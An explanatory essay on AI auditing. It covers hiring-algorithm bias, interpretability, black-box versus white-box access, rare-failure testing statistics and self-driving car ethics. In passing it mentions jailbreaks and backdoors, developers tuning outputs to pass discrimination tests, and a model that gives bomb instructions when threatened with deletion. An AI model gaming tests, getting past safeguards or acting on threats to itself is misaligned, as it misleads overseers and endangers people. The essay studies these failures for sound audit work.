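# Does knowing how machine learning systems work help to assess their social effects?

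## The question and the parts of a learning system that can be examined

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Employers, banks, hospitals, police forces and schools use such systems to make or inform decisions about people. Regulators, courts and researchers try to work out in advance whom those decisions will hurt. They can study the mechanism, meaning what the developers trained the system to do, on which data, and how it turns an input into an output. They can also use behavioural evaluation, which means giving the system inputs and judging the outputs without looking inside. It is not obvious how much studying the mechanism adds to good tests. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, by the philosopher Emanuele Ratti, describes a branch of AI ethics that sets aside a system's technical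 structure and compares its outputs and purposes with norms such as privacy or fairness, which takes little technical expertise.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics had built to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. A model turned each person's record of play into a score between 0 and 1. In the version that the researchers analysed, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". About 42% of applications scored below 0.5. Recruiters were unlikely to look at these again, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average.

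An official at an employment agency who wants to foresee whom this model will harm can use the impact ratio from US guidelines, which is the share of a group that the procedure selects divided by the share for the most selected group. A statistically significant ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested the pymetrics positions this way, 10.6% of them failed for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The disparities don't show when all applications are pooled, because the model recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor had tried to remove such disparities from every model it built.

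So the official would need to know what the model predicts and whose records it learned from. The official would also need to look beyond the model and find out what recruiters do with a low score and how many other employers buy from the same vendor.

### How a system learns

A program written rule by rule is fairly easy to judge in this respect, because the official can read a line such as "reject anyone without a driving licence" and count the people it will turn away. Ratti divides a learning system, which has no such line, into a training sample (the examples), a training engine (the procedure that learns from them) and a learned model, which employers then use.

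Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé screener of a simple and common type, logistic regression, from the records of a large American firm. Such a model describes each résumé by a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ. One of them might be 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not. Each number has a weight w, and the model computes a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

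where b is a constant that training also sets. The training label y is the quantity the model has to predict, here 1 if the firm hired the person after an interview and 0 if it did not. The training objective is a penalty that grows as p moves away from y. A standard training procedure goes through the examples and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. For this type of model the shift is η(y − p)xᵢ, where η is a small step size.

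If a résumé with p = 0.6 contains the word and the firm did not hire the applicant, the word's weight drops by 0.6η. If the word appears more often among people the firm rejected, and nothing else in the résumés accounts for the difference, its weight becomes negative, even though nobody decided that the word should count against anyone. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a case that became public in 2018, in which a résumé-ranking model at Amazon learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

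One can at least print the weights of a logistic regression and look for the word causing the problem. Neural networks, which today's chatbots are built on, also learn by adjusting weights, but they pass the input through many layers of them, and usually no single weight stands for a word or an idea. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

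### Four levels of mechanism

Mechanistic understanding, in the broad sense, is knowledge of how developers trained a system and how it turns inputs into outputs. It has four levels, and someone can understand a system at one level without understanding it at the others.

The objective and its labels are usually the easiest part to examine. For each client, pymetrics used the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model therefore predicted how closely applicants resembled current staff, not how well they would do the job. An official who knew only this could expect the model to repeat patterns in the employer's earlier hiring. But the official could not work out from the label which group would be disadvantaged, because that depends on how people in each group play the games.

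The clearest example of how much the objective can matter comes from Li and colleagues, who compared two designs for choosing which applicants to interview, using the same firm's records. One selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being a successful hire. The other, an "upper confidence bound" design, added a bonus for uncertainty, so that of two applicants with equal predictions, it ranked higher the one whose estimate was less certain. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the firm's recruiters had interviewed, 4.2% of those selected by the first design, and 24.3% of those selected by the second. The researchers estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the people selected by the first design and 27% of those selected by the second, compared with 10% of those selected by the recruiters. These results are simulations on past records. Someone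 who read the two designs could have guessed the direction of the gap, because a firm has fewer past examples from groups it seldom interviewed and its estimates for them are less certain, but hardly anyone could have guessed the size of the gap without running the models.

The training data are a separate level, and they determine which patterns a model can learn. A model trained on few examples from some group will mostly fit the patterns of everyone else. The employer may have no say in which data are used. Castleman and Shen (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that many organisations now screen résumés with general-purpose language models that they have not adapted to the task. Such a model first learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and neither that objective nor the data had anything to do with the vacancy.

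Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the computation inside the learned model, and try to explain a neural network's outputs by the calculations that produce them. They analyze activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. For a given input, the activations at one layer form a list, and this list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much work in the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the distance along that direction measures how strongly the network represents the concept.

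Steering uses that assumption. The researcher adds a multiple of a concept's direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, and runs the rest of the network on the result. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Any change in the output is evidence about what the concept does.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such directions without naming the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one recognisable concept, but they have to check that it does.

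The last level is feedback from the system's outputs to its later training data. A firm learns how an applicant would have done only if it interviews them. When a model passes over a group, the firm collects no outcomes that could show the model was wrong, and the next version is trained on data with the same gap. Li and colleagues updated both of their models with the outcomes of the applicants each one chose, but only the design with the uncertainty bonus gave any value to learning about the rest. An official who examined a single version of a model, however closely, would not see this feedback, because it happens between versions.

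### Who can see what

Outsiders can study these levels only as far as the system's owner lets them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets a person submit inputs of their own design and read the outputs. White-box access lets a person inspect the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in one quantity inside the model would alter another) and train the model further. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the system was developed and how people use it, such as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

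White-box access lets an examiner study the computation inside the model. Outside-the-box access lets them study the objective, the labels and the training data, as well as the feedback if the deployment records are extensive enough. Black-box access shows none of these directly, so an examiner who has only that must infer the mechanism from its results. It is disputed whether this is enough for an audit, which is a structured examination of a system against a stated requirement.

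Testing only a system's outputs can reveal a lot. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an audit in which four language models compared pairs of résumés, one stronger than the other. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one when the stronger one came first. Finding this did not require examining the models' internals, but someone had to think of swapping the order of the résumés.

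Bommasani and colleagues had the scores, the game records and the employers' job positions, and they knew how pymetrics chose its labels. They also had the company run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. They could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, and none of their main findings rests on an analysis of the models' weights.

### From output to effect

A model's output does harm only through its use. Ratti distinguishes a system's task, which is its bare output, from its goal, which is the effect in the world that the output contributes to. Sorting a user profile into a class is a task, and processing a mortgage application with the result is a goal. The mechanism produces an output, a person or an organisation does something with it, and many such uses add up to consequences for people and institutions.

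Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how a system's output affects the decisions people make with it. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants who saw no recommendations, or even-handed ones, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. In that setting, someone who could predict the recommendations could have predicted most of the decisions, and human review was a weak safeguard.

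However, the participants were not filling real jobs, and field evidence on this link is scarce. The study's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said, "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible" (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Even Bommasani and colleagues, who had four years of a vendor's records, do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations.

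Other effects appear only across many decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another and eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. The pymetrics records show a milder form of this pattern on a large scale. If ten models each rejected 42% of applicants independently, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. This calculation is crude because rejection rates differ between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues also used each position's own rate and still found more joint rejections than chance would produce. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications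 to 108 large US companies that did not share a single screening procedure.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in scale to divide evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers effects on people who use the system or encounter its outputs, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. In the paper's example of misinformation, a capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who uses the model and how the application presents its text, and whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as fact-checkers and trusted media.

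Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". In their scheme, evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence, and later layers can affect earlier ones, as when the opinions of the people who label data shape what a model can do. Most of the levels of mechanism fall within the capability layer, alongside ordinary output tests. The scheme therefore shows where evidence about the mechanism belongs, but not how useful that evidence is.

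Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether knowing a system's mechanism helps people predict its outputs better than testing the outputs already does. The second is whether predicting outputs better leads to better predictions of social effects. The first question is close to the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set when they define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

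The answers can differ. An auditor might trace every step one pymetrics model takes to produce its scores and still miss the people whom ten models reject, because repeated rejection depends on how many employers share a vendor. Some knowledge of the mechanism may also help to assess social effects without improving the prediction of any single output. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect repeated rejections before testing any models.

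## The argument over what auditors need to see

In early 2024, AI auditing had no widely adopted norms. As far as the public knew, the developers of the most advanced models gave outside auditors little more than black-box access. Some companies wanted to keep access that limited. When Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated and argued that auditing only inputs and outputs is inadequate.

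Their most direct critic was Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote the 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She runs an auditing firm, ORCAA, and does black-box audits for a living, so she started reading the paper hoping to learn what more she could do with more access. In February 2024 she replied on her blog, mathbabe, with *Black box auditing is fine*. She declared all five of the paper's limitations of black-box access wrong, but she accepts three of them as fact and denies only that those three matter.

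### Five limitations and O'Neil's replies

A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones to try. Casper and colleagues argue that these guesses miss whole classes of failure, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger). O'Neil answers that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated actual people. She regards "understanding" as a misleading goal that even the programmers don't reach. This is a good answer for a hiring model like those of pymetrics, because four years of real applications are a better test than any set of invented ones. But historical data won't reveal a backdoor if nobody has used its trigger yet.

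Auditors with only black-box access also cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as a chatbot's language model and the filters that block certain questions and answers. O'Neil agrees but does not consider this a flaw. In O'Neil's view, if a health-care algorithm treats Black patients badly, the auditor only has to show that, and whoever repairs the algorithm has to find the faulty part. This approach works as long as the parts stay together. If only a filter stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, an audit of the two together does not show how the model will behave for a customer who gets it without the filter.

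The sharpest disagreement is over misleading test results. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the bias. O'Neil replies that an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on many tests. The pymetrics records support her preference for many tests, since the disparities appeared only when researchers tested each position separately.

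Much depends on the word "consistently", though. Suppose a hiring model marks down applicants who live far from the workplace. In a city where Black and White applicants live equally far away, this doesn't affect the racial balance, and the model passes its audit every year. Then the employer opens a branch in a city where most Black applicants live further out, and the same model puts them at a disadvantage from the first day. Someone who knew that the model used distance could have warned the employer. An auditor working from records would find the disparity only after the new branch had turned away enough people. O'Neil did tell a commenter on mathbabe that systems need constant monitoring "because things change in weird ways". Monitoring could help the employer end the harm sooner, but not foresee it.

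Both sides agree that explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that many black-box techniques for explaining a decision fail to identify its real causes, and that the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match how they reached them. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and would rather test for harm. Casper and colleagues propose looking inside the model, but in 2024 this was only partly feasible. They acknowledge in their appendix that a detailed mechanistic understanding of state-of-the-art models "is not yet possible".

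O'Neil's alternative also has a gap, because a rejected applicant can't learn from a statistic about a group why the employer rejected her. In a 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, O'Neil says that most algorithmic harm is statistical and that it is very hard to prove a biased hiring system harmed one particular woman, since the employer may have had a valid reason not to hire her.

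The last limitation is that finding a failure does not show how to repair it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a tester who finds that a model will provide bomb-making instructions if the user threatens to delete it. The tester knows that the safeguard fails, but not why or which part of the model to change. The developer can train the model on the offending prompts, but Casper and colleagues say this may leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil accepts this limitation too, and says that repair is a job for engineers. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

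That is a sensible rule about who should do the repairs. But auditors may also have to judge whether a repair has worked, and it helps to have the model from before and after the repair and the data the developer used to make it.

### What more access would add

White-box access mainly gives auditors better ways to search for failures. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input pushes the model furthest towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers used full access to an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed chatbots at the time, and then tried the attacks on them. An auditor can also change the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with ordinary prompts. Or the auditor can train the model a little further on a few harmful examples to see whether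 an ability the developer suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for a difference, while white-box access lets the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is better evidence than many harmless conversations, although the classifier might be too weak to find the information. A successful classifier would be much weaker evidence that the model adapts its answers, because the activations can contain information about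 a user's politics even if the model gives everyone the same answer.

When Apollo Research announced the paper by Casper and colleagues, three of whom worked there, it said that knowing a model behaves well for good reasons is more useful than only seeing it behave well.

Outside-the-box access is probably more relevant to most questions about social effects. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, an auditor can look for that group's biases. The developer's test results show what has already been tested. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that nobody had noticed. Documents show who made which decisions. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take fewer risks if they know that an auditor will read those documents.

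O'Neil's practice fits this category better than her title suggests. She gets a company's complete records of how it treated its customers, either because clients hand them over or because regulators insist on it, and black-box access in the paper's sense doesn't include such records. MIT Technology Review's *This company audits algorithms to see how biased they are* (2019) also described her firm as examining everything from the programmers to the training data. So the disagreement is narrower than either title implies, and is about whether auditors need the weights and activations and whether they should care about reasons.

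Developers object to fuller access because auditors might leak a model or a trade secret, and a leaked model could help people misuse it. Casper and colleagues take this seriously but think companies can manage the risk. A developer could let auditors run their analyses remotely, on a model that never leaves its servers. This takes care, because certain combinations of weights and activations would let someone reconstruct the model. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. They could also work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, as financial auditors already do. With such measures, the paper argues, auditors would be no more likely to leak secrets than the company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

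The paper says that a rigorous audit requires white-box and thorough outside-the-box access, but that this access is not sufficient. An auditor who can see all of a model's weights may still depend on the client for the next contract, and a poor audit can lead the public to trust a system that it shouldn't. O'Neil shares the worry about misplaced trust and discusses it with the law fellow Kevin Frazier in a podcast episode (Frazier and O'Neil (2026), in *Scaling Laws*).

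### The case for watching what machines do

O'Neil's best argument is a case from before she founded her firm, which she recounts in the SuperDataScience interview. The Attorney General of Illinois was pursuing a payday lender that required borrowers to buy insurance with their loans. When questioned, the company's employees seemed unable to remember how the business worked, but O'Neil had all the data and used it to reconstruct the business. With the compulsory insurance included, the loans cost more than 500% a year, in a state where she puts the legal limit at about 36%. The insurance had never paid out the way real insurance does. The company settled, and O'Neil helped calculate what it owed its customers.

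Those records were more useful than any explanation the company could have given. The lender was already in business, the records were complete, and the law capped interest. Hiring systems often meet the same conditions, and when they do, her method works well.

Five years before this exchange, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) made a broader argument for studying behaviour. It proposed a field that would study machines roughly as biologists study animals, by observing them where they operate. One reason was that companies keep their code and data secret, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. Another was that, even if companies published everything, source code can give "insufficient predictive power" over what a system will do, because its behaviour also depends on its data, its users and the other machines it meets. In a flash crash, for example, trading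 programs react to one another and prices collapse within moments, and nobody could find the cause by examining one program alone. The paper therefore proposed putting randomised experiments and population statistics at the centre of the field.

However, Rahwan and colleagues still thought mechanism mattered. They borrowed a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who asked how a behaviour works, how the individual acquires it, what purpose it serves and how it evolved. For a social media site that promotes whatever keeps people scrolling, the first question is about the algorithm. The question of purpose is about the market, where a site that doesn't do this may lose out to those that do. Researchers who follow the scheme need to answer all four questions, and Rahwan and colleagues call for more work on interpretability. The scheme gives auditors a good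 reason to look beyond the mechanism, but O'Neil goes further and says they can ignore it.

Her method is weaker before a company releases a model, because there are no records of how it has affected people. The auditor still has to invent inputs, which is the problem Casper and colleagues started from. Experiments with volunteers can fill part of the gap, but someone has to decide what to try.

General-purpose chatbots are hard to assess even after release. They accept any text, and their logs have no column that marks a conversation as harmful, whereas a hiring model takes one kind of input and returns a score, and discrimination law defines what to look for. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that she now helps lawyers, including one who represents parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and that she looks for data showing that the harm reaches a whole class of children.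 This is the same method as in Illinois, and it can only start after the harm has happened.

### How many clean tests are enough

Rare harms are a problem for anyone who relies on tests, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

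(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a result with no events would occur less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a death. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

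Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful prompts. For each failure rate, the table gives Kaur's figures for how many tests without a failure are needed to rule it out, and how often a model with that rate would pass all 520 tests.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed (about) | Chance of passing 520 tests |
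|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A few hundred clean tests are good evidence against a harm that occurs once in a hundred requests, and Kaur criticises people who dismiss such tests altogether. But they show little about rarer harms. A clean result on 520 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 5,700 failures in a million similar requests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) puts the usual standard for systems that could cause severe harm at around one failure in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets that standard would take three billion clean tests.

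Even these numbers are optimistic, because test prompts are rarely independent. Many are often variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a set provides only as much information as an independent set about 29% of its size. The 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150, and the upper bound would rise to about 2%. Testing each prompt only once also misses failures, since a model may later grant a request it first refused. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers.

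More tests would solve these problems but would not help with inputs that the tests leave out. Say a model passes 3,000 tests in English, so that its failure rate on such questions is below 0.1%. If 2% of its real users write in a language in which it fails half the time, its overall failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit calculated from the English tests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is partly by design, since the sets imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check how well the sets imitate them.

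Complete historical records avoid this problem when auditors study past use, because they contain the real inputs, but the problem returns as soon as the users change.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) showed that more access can help with rare failures. In one test case, a small language model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords. The developer has trained it further to use a secure comparison, and it fails if it writes a simple one, which can leak information through its running time. The model typically doesn't fail at all in 2,000 runs, and measuring the true rate directly can take hundreds of thousands. The researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word before and after the extra training. They reversed the change and exaggerated it until failures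 became common, measured the failure rate, and used it to calculate the rate for the unaltered fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

An auditor with only black-box access could not use this method, because it requires the word probabilities of both versions of the model. But it doesn't require understanding how the model works, and Reichherzer and colleagues did not examine any activations. They also had to know beforehand which failure to look for and which prompts to use.

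*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) deals with the harder case, in which deployment exposes users to conditions that the tests rarely sampled. It proves that no black-box test can then reliably estimate the risk, even if the tester chooses each question based on the previous answers. A tester who can probe the model's internals can get around this limit, but only under the proof's assumptions, one of which is that the internals carry a readable sign of the dangerous condition.

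## How facts about machine learning changed the ethics of self-driving cars

O'Neil and her opponents disagree about how to find harms, but mostly agree on which harms to look for. In the ethics of self-driving cars, a fact about training changed what people looked for. For years, much of the debate was about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Then several philosophers looked at how engineers build these cars and concluded that the engineers face a different moral question.

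### The trolley case and the Moral Machine

Trolley cases go back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Philosophers compare such cases to work out what matters morally besides the number of deaths.

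The trolley problem is easy to adapt to self-driving cars. Five pedestrians run into the road, and the car can avoid them only by swerving and killing someone on the pavement. Unlike a human driver, a programmer has time to think about this choice. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how newspapers took up the comparison around 2015 and how a team of psychologists and behavioural economists turned it into a huge survey, the Moral Machine.

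The survey ran on a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019), each visitor saw about 13 scenarios and chose one of two outcomes in each. The scenarios set people against animals, the old against the young, and pedestrians who obeyed the signals against those who didn't. The site collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. The researchers argued that they had a duty to ask because the public may reject cars that crash in ways it finds unacceptable, and if self-driving cars become much safer than human drivers, rejecting them will lead to unnecessary deaths.

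Three of the researchers then helped to propose a voting system for cars, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts. One of them was Iyad Rahwan, who also led the proposal for a science of machine behaviour. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) explains how the system would work. An algorithm would use each person's answers to estimate how much weight they give to each feature of a scenario, then average the weights across the population. In a dilemma, the car would score each option by multiplying each of its features by that feature's average weight and adding up the results. It would then choose the option with the highest score.

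The survey itself also has a weakness, because it forces people to choose which side the car should save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a smaller study that let people say the car should treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. A better survey could fix this problem, but it would not answer the objection from machine learning.

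### The argument from training

Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the name "Trolley Optimism" for the view that engineers should program cars to copy the right verdicts about trolley cases, whether those verdicts come from philosophers or from the public. They reject this view, but they disagree with critics who had called trolley cases unrealistic because real crashes involve uncertainty and legal liability. They reply that a thought experiment can include both, for example with a switch that has only an 80% chance of working.

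Basl and Behrends base their own objection on the fact that a trained car has no line of code for each kind of crash. If developers want it to swerve when five pedestrians run into the road, they can put such scenarios into the training data and mark swerving as the desired output. So they have to decide how much of the data to devote to crashes. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about this. One wants half the data to be about crashes, because she thinks it is extremely important that the car does the right thing even in a rare situation. Her colleague wants no crash data, because the car will seldom be in an unavoidable crash and so much crash training could make it worse at ordinary driving or even get it into crashes more often.

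Suppose a trolley case has convinced both of them that they should save as many lives as possible. That principle applies to all of the car's driving, most of which happens when nobody is in danger yet. If the colleague is right about the side effects of the crash data, they should leave it out. The car might then steer into five people to spare one, and they can regret this while still believing that they followed the principle correctly.

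Some invented numbers make the conflict easier to see. Two versions of a car drive the same distance, and for each version

deaths = number of unavoidable crashes × average deaths per crash

Under plan A, the developers use no crash data. The car gets into 10 unavoidable crashes and handles them badly, killing 3 people in each, for 30 deaths in total. Under plan B, half the data are about crashes. The car handles each crash well, killing only 1 person, but it gets into 40 crashes, for 40 deaths in total. Anyone who compared the cars only by how they handle a single crash would choose plan B, even though it causes ten more deaths.

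Plan B would be better if crash training raised the number of crashes from 10 to only 20, because 20 people would then die under it. Each crash kills 3 people under plan A and 1 under plan B, so plan A is better only if crash training more than triples the number of crashes. Basl and Behrends don't claim to know the real ratio. They assume for the sake of argument that crash training harms ordinary driving, and they don't endorse any particular way of training cars.

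How well a self-driving car drives may matter more than how it chooses whom to sacrifice in a crash. Nyholm reports that the first person to die in a car that was driving itself, in 2016, was in a Tesla whose sensors failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. Deciding in advance whom the car should sacrifice would not have helped him.

Behrends and Basl's later chapter, *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), extends the lesson to moral arguments about any technology that uses machine learning.

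### One decision after another

Heather Roff, a researcher then at the Brookings Institution, had reached a similar conclusion from a different piece of engineering. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected most self-driving cars to rely on a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the world is in some state at each moment, but the car can't observe it completely, because a parked van may hide a child. The software therefore keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it as sensor readings come in. A policy π determines which action follows from which belief. After each action the software receives a reward r, and the training procedure searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

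V(b₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here b₀ is the belief at the start, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Unlike the bystander at the switch, who makes one choice and knows what will follow, the car takes a long series of actions without certainty about any of them. Its speed as it approaches the van may matter more than anything it does once the child appears. Roff adds that a learning system needs many attempts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. Developers who wanted to teach a car about trolley cases would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right answer each time. Roff argues that the math can't help unless they already know the right answer, and philosophers don't agree on what it is.

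She thinks designers make the moral decisions when they set the rewards. For example, again with invented numbers, a car approaching a crossing might lose 1 point for time and comfort if it slows down. If it keeps the same speed, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, for which the designers have set a penalty of C points. The expected penalty for not slowing down is C/1,000, so the car slows down only if C is above 1,000. Whoever sets C decides how much risk pedestrians bear at every crossing in the city, and may never think of it as an ethical decision.

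Engineers make similar choices without machine learning. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a designer can express the goal of steering as a quantity for the controller to minimise, such as the error between the car's path and the desired one. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies adjustable weights to an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, where obeying the rules can conflict with efficiency and comfort.

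### What trolley cases are still good for

The best defence of trolley cases concedes much to the engineers. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, considers the objection that answers based on trolley cases require a car to follow written rules, while real cars rely on neural networks. Keeling says this objection defeats the "collision optimisation algorithms" that some philosophers had designed, which take a trolley case as input and return the actions the car is permitted to perform. These algorithms also need information the car can't have, such as how likely each person is to survive.

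But he thinks trolley cases have another use, which is to find out what matters morally. He borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a method for making decisions and an account of what makes an action right. A theory can be correct about what makes actions right even if nobody should use it to make decisions while driving.

In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the self-driving car brakes, he will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into him, only he will die. If only the amount of harm matters, the car is required to run him over. Keeling expects most of us to think that the car is allowed to brake. If it is, something else matters too, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

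He also has an answer to the complaint about uncertainty. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the best action is the one with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to a possible state of the world and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would bring about in it. Uncertainty affects the probabilities. Trolley cases are meant to help with u, and somebody has to choose u whether or not the outcome is certain.

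This defence mostly holds despite the argument from training. Basl and Behrends themselves use a trolley case to support the principle of saving the most lives, and object only to copying the verdict into the car. Keeling's view also fills a gap in Roff's, because the person who sets the cost of a collision needs a way to decide what should count towards it. His view is relevant even to the comparison of 30 deaths with 40, which treats all deaths alike. If the 30 were all pedestrians and the 40 were all passengers who had accepted the risk, some people would prefer plan B.

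The defence seems weaker on how to get from a principle to a training plan. In the motorcycle case, we know who will die and what the car would do to them. A developer who chooses training data shifts risks among thousands of strangers, without killing any particular person or letting any particular person die. It isn't obvious that killing is worse than letting die in that kind of choice, and trolley cases weren't designed to test whether it is. Keeling hopes that philosophers and engineers will work this out together during design, but he doesn't show how any principle would lead to an engineering decision.

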